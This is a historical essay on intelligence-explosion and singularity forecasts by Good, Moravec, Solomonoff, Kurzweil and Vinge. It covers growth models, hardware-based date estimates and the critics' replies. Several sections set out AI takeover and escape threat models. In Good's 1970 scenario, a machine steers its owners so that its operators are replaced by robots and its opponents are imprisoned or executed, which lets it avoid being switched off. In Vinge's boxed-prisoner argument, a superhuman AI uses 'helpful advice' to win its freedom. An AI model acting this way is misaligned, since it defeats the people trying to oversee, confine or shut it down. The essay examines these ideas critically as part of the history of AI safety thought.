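Good never stated the seventh step, which contains the assumption about returns to research. He wrote only that the explosion would follow "unquestionably". If each gain is half the one before, the first six steps still hold because every machine designs a better successor, but the improvement levels off. Good's stated premises therefore place no constraint on the exponent p in the growth model. Chalmers later made the missing assumption explicit as his proportionality thesis, and Yudkowsky restated Good's paragraph as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment".

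Part of Good's conclusion, that human intelligence would be left far behind, does not depend on an explosion, because an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses human intelligence by definition. The harder step is from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one. Good covered this with his claim about double the cost, which is a second assumption about returns, to spending on a bigger machine rather than to research on a better one.

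His main support for it was the comparison between babies. Newton's brain presumably took few more resources to grow than anyone else's, so a small physical difference can make a large difference to achievement. This shows that some small changes have large effects, but a designer would still have to find the right ones. Good's own figures suggest that adding neurons may not be enough. He noted in 1959 that the chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as the human one, and in 1965 that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person. The only conclusion he drew from the whale figure was a joke that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

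Good himself raised one objection about returns, in an endnote to the 1962 essay. A brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as companies and countries can grow too large to run well. This would explain why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make a person top-heavy, which would not be a problem for a machine. In a bracketed comment at the end of the essay, "A. Ed.", presumably one of his fellow editors, objected that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Good had promised giant strides every month, but he did not answer this objection in either the essay or the later paper.

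Good anticipated the objection that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, as one does in a science fiction story he mentioned. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, so it would not have to be replaced.

### The condition of docility

In the paper's most famous line, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the passage without this condition, and Barrat complains that writers almost always leave it out.

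The omission changes the meaning, because docility determines whether people can safely stop inventing. The explosion does not depend on it, since a disobedient machine could design successors just as well. The condition is also oddly circular, because Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, but they could rely on its instructions only if it was already on their side.

Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and answered people who proposed simply keeping someone ready to switch it off. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in lukeprog's timeline, that the machine could advise its owners to choose as operators older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and to pay them well. It could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed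 as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later imprisoned or executed.

In this story the machine gets its way by giving advice that people find convenient to follow. Others use force on its behalf, but only at the end. The argument therefore applies even to a computer with no body or weapons, as long as its owners are used to taking its advice. The argument would fail if the owners refused all advice about the machine's own staffing, but Good evidently thought such discipline unlikely. He concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

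Good argued that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too soon to think about them. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the implications and safeguards by 1980, and proposed that somebody start an association for this.

In the 1970 paper, Good also considered what would be lost if the machines took over and people died out. If the machines were not conscious, their society would continue in complex and interesting ways, but nobody would be there to experience it. Good gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero. He ranked it above many past human societies, in which a few lived in luxury and most in misery, because he judged the utility of those societies to be negative. This comparison leaves out everything that people might have gone on to achieve, which he had valued at a megakeynes.

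In 1982 Good asked what an ethical machine would need to know. Philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years and had not come close to solving its problems. Good did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them afterwards. The difficulty, as with docility, is that the builders would have to trust the answers of a machine whose ethics they had not yet settled.

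### "Survival" and "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biographical note. He wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After his death in 2009, his former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat, who published the important lines. In them Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he said he had written during the Cold War. He now suspected that the word "survival" in it should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote of himself that "he thinks we are lemmings", and he believed that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

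Barrat is the only source for this note, and he had a stake in it because his book argues that superintelligence will probably end badly. But there is no particular reason to doubt it, since he quotes it directly and explains how he obtained it, and its playful tone resembles that of Good's other writings.

It is less clear how much Good had changed his mind. Pendleton remembered that he had changed it about the intelligence explosion, but in the lines Barrat quotes, Good doesn't question whether an explosion will happen. The bad outcome was not new to him, since he had mentioned extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965. He had changed his estimate of which outcome was more likely, and he gave a political reason. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines joining together of their own accord, with the United Nations in charge of the result, but by 1998 he expected rivalry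 between countries to defeat any attempt at control.

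## Moravec, Solomonoff and Kurzweil: dates drawn from computer power

Good named several dates for the first ultraintelligent machine, but they were guesses. From the 1970s on, other writers tried to calculate the date. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, plotted how quickly computers were getting cheaper, and found the year in which the curve would reach their estimate for the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did more than anyone to develop this method, and he revised his figures for thirty years.

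At Stanford, Moravec was writing a program to steer a vehicle by television camera, and the computer took several minutes to process each picture. Such slowness led him to conclude, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), that AI researchers were using machines about a million times too weak. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

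### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's best-known calculation comes from his book *Mind Children* (1988). He repeated it in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book. He started the calculation with the retina because biologists understood it well and computer vision programs already did roughly the same job.

1. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, for instance whether it contains an edge or a movement, about ten times a second.
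2. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out one such result. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second.
3. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain.
4. The computing power that a dollar could buy had risen a thousandfold every twenty years. A desktop computer was about a million times too weak, so it would catch up in forty years, or around 2028.

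The best supercomputers were only 10,000 times too weak. Moravec expected them to close the gap in a little over twenty years, although at his own rate it would take nearly 27.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, dropped the compromise and scaled up from the retina by volume alone, arriving at 100 trillion instructions a second. The requirement had risen tenfold, but the date hardly moved because computers were improving faster. Their performance had doubled every two years after the war and was now doubling every year.

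| Forecast | Basis of the brain estimate | Power required | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Switching rate of 40 billion neurons, checked against the visual system | About a million times a standard research computer | About 1988, for a million dollars |
| 1988–89 | Retina × 10,000 | 10 trillion instructions a second | Supercomputer around 2010, personal computer around 2028 |
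| 1998 | Retina × 100,000 | 100 trillion instructions a second | Home computer before 2030 |

Moravec thought chess supported the last estimate. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions a second when playing chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had an independent measure of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

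The economist Robin Hanson complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections (Hanson 1998, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*). In the same exchange, Sandberg argued that the retina is too specialised to represent the rest of the brain. He based his own estimate on the cortex, which he divided into about 100 million columns of neurons. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links, and if each link carries 100 signals a second, the brain handles 10¹⁶ events a second. Moravec replied that the useful result of a computation matters, not the amount of switching that produces it. He defended volume as a measure by arguing that evolution could as easily make two small neurons as one large one.

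Sandberg's figure is a hundred times Moravec's, but this difference delays the predicted date by less than seven years if computer power doubles annually, and by about thirteen at the slower rate of 1988. The date depends far more on whether the trend continues and whether computing power is what AI lacks. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the same method to argue for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, and Vinge based his range of 2005 to 2030 on the trend in hardware.

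### Uploading and the mind children

Moravec did not want people to be left as spectators while machines explored the universe. He considered genetic engineering, but thought it would produce only second-rate robots, made of protein and limited by slow neurons. His alternative was mind uploading. In the 1978 version, a surgeon replaces the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons. The version that Moravec published a decade later goes layer by layer:

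1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top layer and record its signals.
2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and runs it on a nearby computer, feeding it the same inputs as the living tissue.
3. Surgeon and patient compare the program's output with that of the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two almost match.
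4. The patient presses a button. Electrodes now override the surrounding neurons, so that they receive the program's signals instead of the tissue's. The patient presses and releases the button several times and should notice no difference.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the unused tissue, and starts on the next layer.
6. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand and the old body dies. The surgeon then connects the program to a new body of the patient's choice.

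The gradual procedure is meant to show that the patient survives, since the train of thought never breaks off. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose was not persuaded when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990. He thought a patient might easily fail to notice the loss of a small piece of brain, and that awareness could fade away as more pieces were removed. The button can't settle this, because if the program reproduces the tissue's signals accurately, the patient will say that nothing has changed whether or not anyone is still conscious. The button tests only whether the copy works, and Moravec had to assume that a working copy is the same person.

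Even on that assumption, the original person might not survive for long. An uploaded mind could run a thousand times faster, keep backup copies, travel between planets as a laser signal, and merge memories with other minds. Moravec had offered uploading "for the egomaniacs among us" in his 1978 essay, but he expected the temptation to replace one's own skills with better ones to be overwhelming. In the long run, he wrote, people would remember mostly other people's experiences.

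Moravec thought the main heirs would be the machines. He expected people to put them to work as programmers and engineers improving their own software and hardware, with each generation cleverer and cheaper than the last. This is Good's loop, driven by economic competition. Societies that relied more on machines would expand faster, especially in space, and their human members would become a "parasitic drag". The ratio of people to machines would approach zero. Moravec accepted this because he thought of the machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit human culture but not human genes, hence the title *Mind Children*. Some people in today's AI industry express a similar wish for machine successors.

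Moravec knew that such machines threatened human existence, but he argued for building them anyway. In a passage of *Mind Children* that lukeprog quotes, he argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a culture that did not grow. A bigger and more capable culture could deal with bigger dangers, which are rarer, and one that grew fast enough would have "a finite chance of surviving forever".

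The mathematics is sound. A constant risk of 1% per century reduces the chance of surviving forever to zero. If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in each later one, the chance is about 81%, because the risks add up to a finite total. But Moravec's list includes only dangers from outside, and a culture of rapidly evolving machines might create new ones. The argument also treats the survival of culture as a substitute for the survival of people. A remedy in which the human population dwindles to nothing offers little to someone who fears an asteroid because it would kill everyone.

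### Solomonoff's infinity point

Moravec's curves show hardware improving at the pace of the human computer industry. Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where modern AI research began, asked what would happen once machines joined the research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to fifty years to develop. Within perhaps ten or fifteen years after that, he expected a machine to match human ability in a few fields, such as mathematics and computer science, and its owners could then buy copies of it.

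Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. Solomonoff wrote two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first describes spending. R is the amount of money spent each year on artificial researchers, so the community grows faster as computers get cheaper. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones. The second equation describes research. With the human community alone, the cost of computing halves every four years, which fixes A at 0.173. A community twice as large halves it every two years. Together the equations give

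dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, its growth depends on c², the case p = 2 in the simple model of self-improvement. Researchers make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers add researchers. The community therefore becomes infinite at a definite time, which Solomonoff called the infinity point. It comes after about 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21½ years if R is 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long.

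To arrive at a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion in 1985 but $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from that point makes R equal to 0.1, which puts the infinity point around 2036.

Most of the growth in the model comes at the very end. The community takes a little over five years to double, and an observer who saw only those years would have little reason to expect the later growth. After ten years the community is about twelve times its original size, and it reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point.

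Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, pointing out that infinities in science usually show that the equations are no longer valid. He settled for a growth factor of at least 100, which he likened to receiving a century's inventions, from relativity to the laser, in a single year. He admitted that continued falls in the cost of computing would eventually depend on technologies nobody had discovered, for which there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

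The second equation contains a stronger assumption, that twice as many researchers always make computers improve twice as fast. If research yields less as ideas get harder to find, the acceleration may be much weaker or disappear. The model also allows no time for building factories. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that the model could err in the other direction, because the parts of one large machine could cooperate far better than separate scientists can. A machine ten times as large might therefore do much more than ten times the work.

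### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The most famous dates in this timetable come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution, biological or technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. He concluded that progress is exponential, and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises because success attracts more resources. He calculated that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

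Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of computing power per dollar since 1900, similar to Moravec's. It runs through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-curve, with slow early progress, a steep rise and then a plateau, but a new one took over as the old one approached its limits. He inferred that the overall trend would also outlast integrated circuits.

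In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges would be unable to tell it from a person in conversation. He set the singularity at 2045, based on estimates of computing power. He assumed that one brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and so all living people together perform about 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases would have a billion times the power of all human brains.

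In this calculation, 2045 is the year when computing hardware reaches a certain capacity. Kurzweil equated calculations with intelligence, and his forecast did not depend on a machine that redesigns itself. He also left sixteen years between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and expected computing power per dollar to continue along much the same curve during that time. In Solomonoff's model, artificial researchers would bend that curve sharply upwards. Kurzweil expected people to share in the change by connecting their brains to computers. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

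Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for MIT Technology Review. They objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics and that past trends can stop. They also argued that faster hardware would not be enough without software as capable as the mind, which they thought required a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. In their view, this understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about a complex natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They called this effect the "complexity brake".

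Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that many reliable laws describe the combined result of unpredictable events, as the laws of thermodynamics do for the movements of molecules. He argued that not every part of the brain needs its own explanation, because the genome contains far too little information to specify each connection separately. On software, he cited a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

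The example is a good answer to the claim that software progresses slowly, but it also counts against Kurzweil's own method. If algorithms can contribute 43 times as much as hardware, a chart of hardware prices is a poor guide to when a given ability will arrive. The planning problem also had a precise definition and an easy measure of success, both of which were missing for researchers who wanted a program with common sense.

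The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis attacked the curve itself in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that nothing grows exponentially forever, and that apparent exponentials are the early parts of S-curves. The usual equation for such a curve is

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/M)

where M is the ceiling. While x is small compared with M, the last factor is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 10%, which is hard to see in noisy data. Kurzweil had used Modis's own list of milestones in the history of the universe and of life to illustrate accelerating change. Modis fitted an S-curve to the list and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak.

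Kurzweil answered this kind of criticism by arguing that technologies succeed one another, with a new S-curve beginning as the old one flattens. Modis thought that the succession would itself form a larger S-curve. Past data are not enough to tell who is right, because both views imply nearly the same history until the larger curve starts to flatten. Modis is surely right that some ceiling exists, but he didn't show that it lies below the computing power of a human brain, or even of a billion human brains.

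### The forecasts and the record

Moravec's first forecast failed badly. In 1978 he expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years. At the time, he priced a processor and memory at $1,000. They were somewhat less powerful than the standard research computer, which ran just under a million instructions a second. By his own later account, a low-end personal computer at the same price in 1990 ran about a million.

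The forecast in *Mind Children* was much more accurate. As Moravec noted, by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. The Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* lists IBM's Blue Gene, a $30 million supercomputer, at over 100 trillion operations a second, Moravec's higher figure for the brain. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $2,000 with a listed peak of roughly the same speed. The card's figure counts simple arithmetic operations carried out in parallel, whereas Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, but his date of 2030 for home computers was evidently close.

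Nothing like a human mind appeared on the Virginia Tech machine, but Moravec had never claimed that one would appear automatically. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to begin rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, decades after the first sufficiently powerful computers. His dates for robots were still too early. In 1989 he thought affordable computers for a general-purpose robot that could climb stairs and handle objects would be possible by about 2000, and he expected a rapidly growing industry to follow.

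Moravec's calculation, and the date he drew from it, left out the computing needed for training. The retina figure covers only the computing needed to run a finished brain. Although Moravec predicted in 1998 that supercomputers at the factory would train programs on large sets of examples, and that robots with modest processors would then run copies, he did not allow for this training in his date. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A computer running at Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second would need about a century for that, and GPT-3 was well below human ability at many tasks.

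Moravec underestimated how much people would spend on AI. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when "original-model humans" were cheap, so he expected AI to arrive only once such a machine cost $1,000. David Villa, a reader, objected in the peer commentary that a somewhat larger investment might produce a machine beyond human level, which could then improve itself. Moravec replied that this would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw a need for it. AI companies have since spent far more than that on computers for training, so powerful AI systems arrived in data centres long before they could run on home computers.

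The forecasts also did not account for the discovery of better algorithms. Allen and Greaves recognised this, but they were wrong to think that advanced software would first require a detailed theory of the brain. Today's language models learn from huge quantities of text, and their designers needed no such theory. It is too early to judge Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

Moravec argued that algorithms were secondary. AI research, he wrote, had stood still from 1960 to 1990 because the computers available to it stayed at about a million instructions a second. Once computers became faster, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. Hanson pointed out that many researchers had avoided these fields because they needed so much computing. Other problems might be limited by how much a program knows, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those.

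When Hanson pressed him, Moravec made a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If their employer dismissed all but ten and spent the savings on supercomputers, the ten would have enough in year 14. Moravec did not recommend this, because he thought AI needed more trial and error than ten people could do. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include the number of trials needed and how quickly researchers could carry them out. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

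## Vernor Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took his dates from the same hardware trend as Moravec, but he was mainly interested in what nobody could forecast. He later recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine Omni. Vinge gives this date in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, where he calls the column his first "in-print fling at the Singularity". History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* wrongly dates it to January 1993.

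### The novelist's problem

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already troubled science fiction writers because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. In his view, a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

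An author can describe a spaceship without knowing how to build one, but has to think of everything that a character thinks of. The author can spend a month constructing a puzzle that a fictional detective solves in a minute, so a book can portray a mind much quicker than its author's, but it can't contain an insight that the author never had.

Vinge's novels avoid the problem in different ways. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), as Reactor summarises it, most of humanity has disappeared and the plot concerns the people who missed the event. They were inside stasis fields, where no time passes, and emerge into a murder mystery on a deserted Earth. The singularity apparently took place during the years they skipped, as the SF Encyclopedia points out, so Vinge never had to show it. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he divided the galaxy into zones and made advanced minds possible only in some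 of them. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, the transhumanist philosopher Max More considered this a clever solution.

### Four routes and a window

In March 1993 NASA held a symposium, *Vision 21*, on the science that people would need to explore space over the next thousand years. Moravec and Vinge were both keynote speakers. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He described four ways in which this might come about:

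1. Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between computers and their users becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge thought that having several routes was a reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it seems because the routes could all fail together. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in 2003 he added in notes to the paper that the fourth indirectly does too.

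The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. To avoid a forecast that could be postponed forever, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still found this range reasonable. He thought the software would probably involve many false starts, so the first self-aware machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

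Vinge based his expectation of rapid change on an analogy with evolution. Animals seldom adapt faster than natural selection, which tests designs in the real world. People can run through "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected an equally radical change from machines that ran such simulations much faster still, and he saw no reason why they would not create even more intelligent machines in even less time. He imagined the post-human era starting within a month or two, or even a day or two. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the knowledge that goes into it, so a machine that lacked some crucial fact about the world would still have to wait for an experiment.

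Vinge credited Good with the essence of this runaway process. He quoted Good's famous passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, but complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This is fair criticism of the passage, but Good had written about both extermination and a machine takeover elsewhere. When Vinge looked closely at the 1965 paper for his notes, he found more in it than he had quoted. Good had also proposed chess teams of people and computers, as Vinge did in 1993.

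Vinge mainly added to Good's idea that there is a limit to what people can predict about the world after the singularity, and that superhuman intelligence could come from something other than an AI project. He also regarded superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity, unlike von Neumann in the conversation that Ulam reported. Without such minds, he thought, technology would produce only a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed.

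### Competition and confinement

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood and greatly feared the threat, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A ban would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. In notes from 2003, he considered an arms race between two countries the most nightmarish case. If the transition took only a few hundred hours, the equivalent of decades of espionage might take place in the last few hours.

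This argument fits awkwardly with Vinge's belief that nobody could control the result. If even the winner of the race would lose control, a government that understood this would have no reason to compete. Vinge could reply that the earlier steps are profitable and nobody can tell which step will be the last, or that competitors may overestimate their ability to stay in control. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on what people know and believe. Because that could change, the replies show that the event would be hard to prevent but not that it is inevitable.

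The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In response, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the masters. He had little doubt that, over some years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

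The difference in speed also disadvantages the prisoner. If the masters take a minute to answer a message, the prisoner waits nearly two years for the reply, so it has plenty of time to plan but learns about the masters only at their pace. The prisoner's plan also fails if the masters never act on its advice. But people who build such a machine presumably want to use what it tells them, and in their case Vinge's argument is convincing. He rejected built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, on similar grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

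Vinge called the prisoner "weakly superhuman" because it only thinks faster than a person. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would be profoundly different, as a human mind is from a dog's. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching a single human insight.

### Amplified people

Vinge wanted researchers to pay more attention to intelligence amplification, or IA, the use of computers to extend human minds. He thought it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because in people "the hardest development problems have already been solved". His proposals ranged from human-computer chess teams to direct links between computers and the brain. He noted that a link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose words from menus. He also suggested connecting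 the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures. He thought the Internet was making the fastest progress and might lead to the singularity before anything else did.

Vinge had hoped to show that intelligence amplification (IA) was also clearly safer, but concluded that he could not. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that millions of years of evolution had made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign.

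Vinge was troubled even by the best outcome, in which people became their own superhuman successors and lived as long as the universe allowed. A mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have for the person it had once been. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to live forever as the same person, and friendlier or better-controlled technology would not remove it.

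### If the singularity never comes

Vinge took seriously the possibility that he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of the day might be ten billion times too weak. If they were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Progress would then end, though people would have very powerful machines and would probably think of the period as a golden age.

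By 2003 Vinge considered software the stronger objection. Engineers might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-joking law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, in which the maximum effectiveness of software is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

E = k·log H

If hardware power, H, doubles at regular intervals, E rises only linearly. For a machine with a power of a million units, doubling E would take a millionfold increase in hardware, and doubling it again would take a further trillionfold increase. Vinge had first proposed the law in 1998, and admitted then that it was not a proper law because he had not defined the effectiveness of software.

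Vinge did, however, suggest how to tell which outcome was more likely. If programmers of very large systems kept to deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods and began to describe their systems as if they were animals, the singularity was probably on its way.

### The exchange of 1998

Vinge stated the limit on prediction in its most extreme form in a 1995 Wired article, excerpted by Elon University, where he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Robin Hanson later wanted a proper examination of the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that Hanson invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the debate on the Extropians' email list.

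In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of another few years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson had argued that a creature with human powers of thought could understand higher minds at least in general terms, if perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. He still favoured the stronger claim by intuition, but he increasingly saw the merits of a more modest picture, in which a superhuman's conscious mind might be no deeper than a person's but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

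Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument on the list. Many people assumed that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, which understand nothing about human society. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that insects don't understand anything, so the right comparison was between how well their instincts work with people and how well they work with the rest of their surroundings. He thought they worked reasonably well with people. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. People might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans even if they couldn't follow their thoughts.

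Finney's examples are a little too comforting, because the human abilities that most threaten a butterfly are the ones it cannot model. Its instinct to avoid large animals does not protect it from insecticide or from a farmer who ploughs up its meadow.

Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that companies were already superhuman minds, since they make products too complicated for any one person to understand. Michael Lorrey compared the singularity to a horizon, which moves away as people advance. Vinge agreed that it would look like a horizon to someone who became more than human. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, and doubted that the same "us" would be there to experience it.

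Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, soon accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to the question of speed. He pointed out that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that much faster computers had not made it accelerate much further. Finney suggested that computers might still make up too little of the world's brainpower to matter. Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all because of software complexity, but did not explain the ranking. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle", and concluded that Vinge's singularity seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

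### Predicting a cleverer mind

The strong claim does not follow from greater intelligence alone. People who cannot predict Deep Blue's exact moves can still predict that it will beat an ordinary player, because they know its goal and the rules it must follow. A superhuman machine would have to obey the laws of physics, and Vinge accepted the physicist Michael Nielsen's point that some clearly stated goals would remain unattainable even for such a machine. But people might not know the machine's goals. Most of the uncertainty about the outcome would come from this, and greater intelligence would make it matter more, because a more capable machine could change the world further in pursuit of its goals.

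Vinge's second reason was that superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, so that ideas such as "self" would no longer apply. This is a fairly detailed prediction about posthumans. He also predicted that they would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people left behind. Such statements contradict "completely unknowable" but are consistent with the milder claim of 1998. Vinge was aware of the tension and joked that he had no business speculating.

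His practical advice also requires the milder claim, because it makes sense only if people can know something about how their choices would affect the world after the singularity. In 1993 he compared the singularity to an avalanche that people might make less harmful by choosing how to start it. In 1998 he called speculation about superhumans "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was slow.

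### The forecast in 2026

The thirty years in Vinge's opening prediction ended in March 2023, and his wider window runs to 2030. Whether the forecast had come true by late 2026 depends on what counts as superhuman intelligence. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks in any written intelligence test. By such a loose standard, the event had already happened. His description of a computer that is "awake" is not much help either, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness.

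Vinge's paper also contains a more useful standard, which is whether greater-than-human intelligence "drives progress". According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI systems that companies had disclosed by 2026 did not meet it, because people still set the research agenda.

The signs of failure Vinge described did not appear in the form he expected. Computing performance did not level off in the early 2000s. Leading AI systems were neural networks that learn from examples, which is much closer to the biological approach than to the deterministic programming Vinge worried about. Murphy's Counterpoint could still apply to them if each fixed gain in ability requires multiplying computing power again.

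## The Extropians and organised transhumanism

Vinge's critics argued with him in 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a movement that had begun in California ten years earlier. The Extropians hoped to live far longer, think better and leave the Earth. They saw self-improving machines as only one possible way to achieve this, and the oldest of their immediate sources was not about computers.

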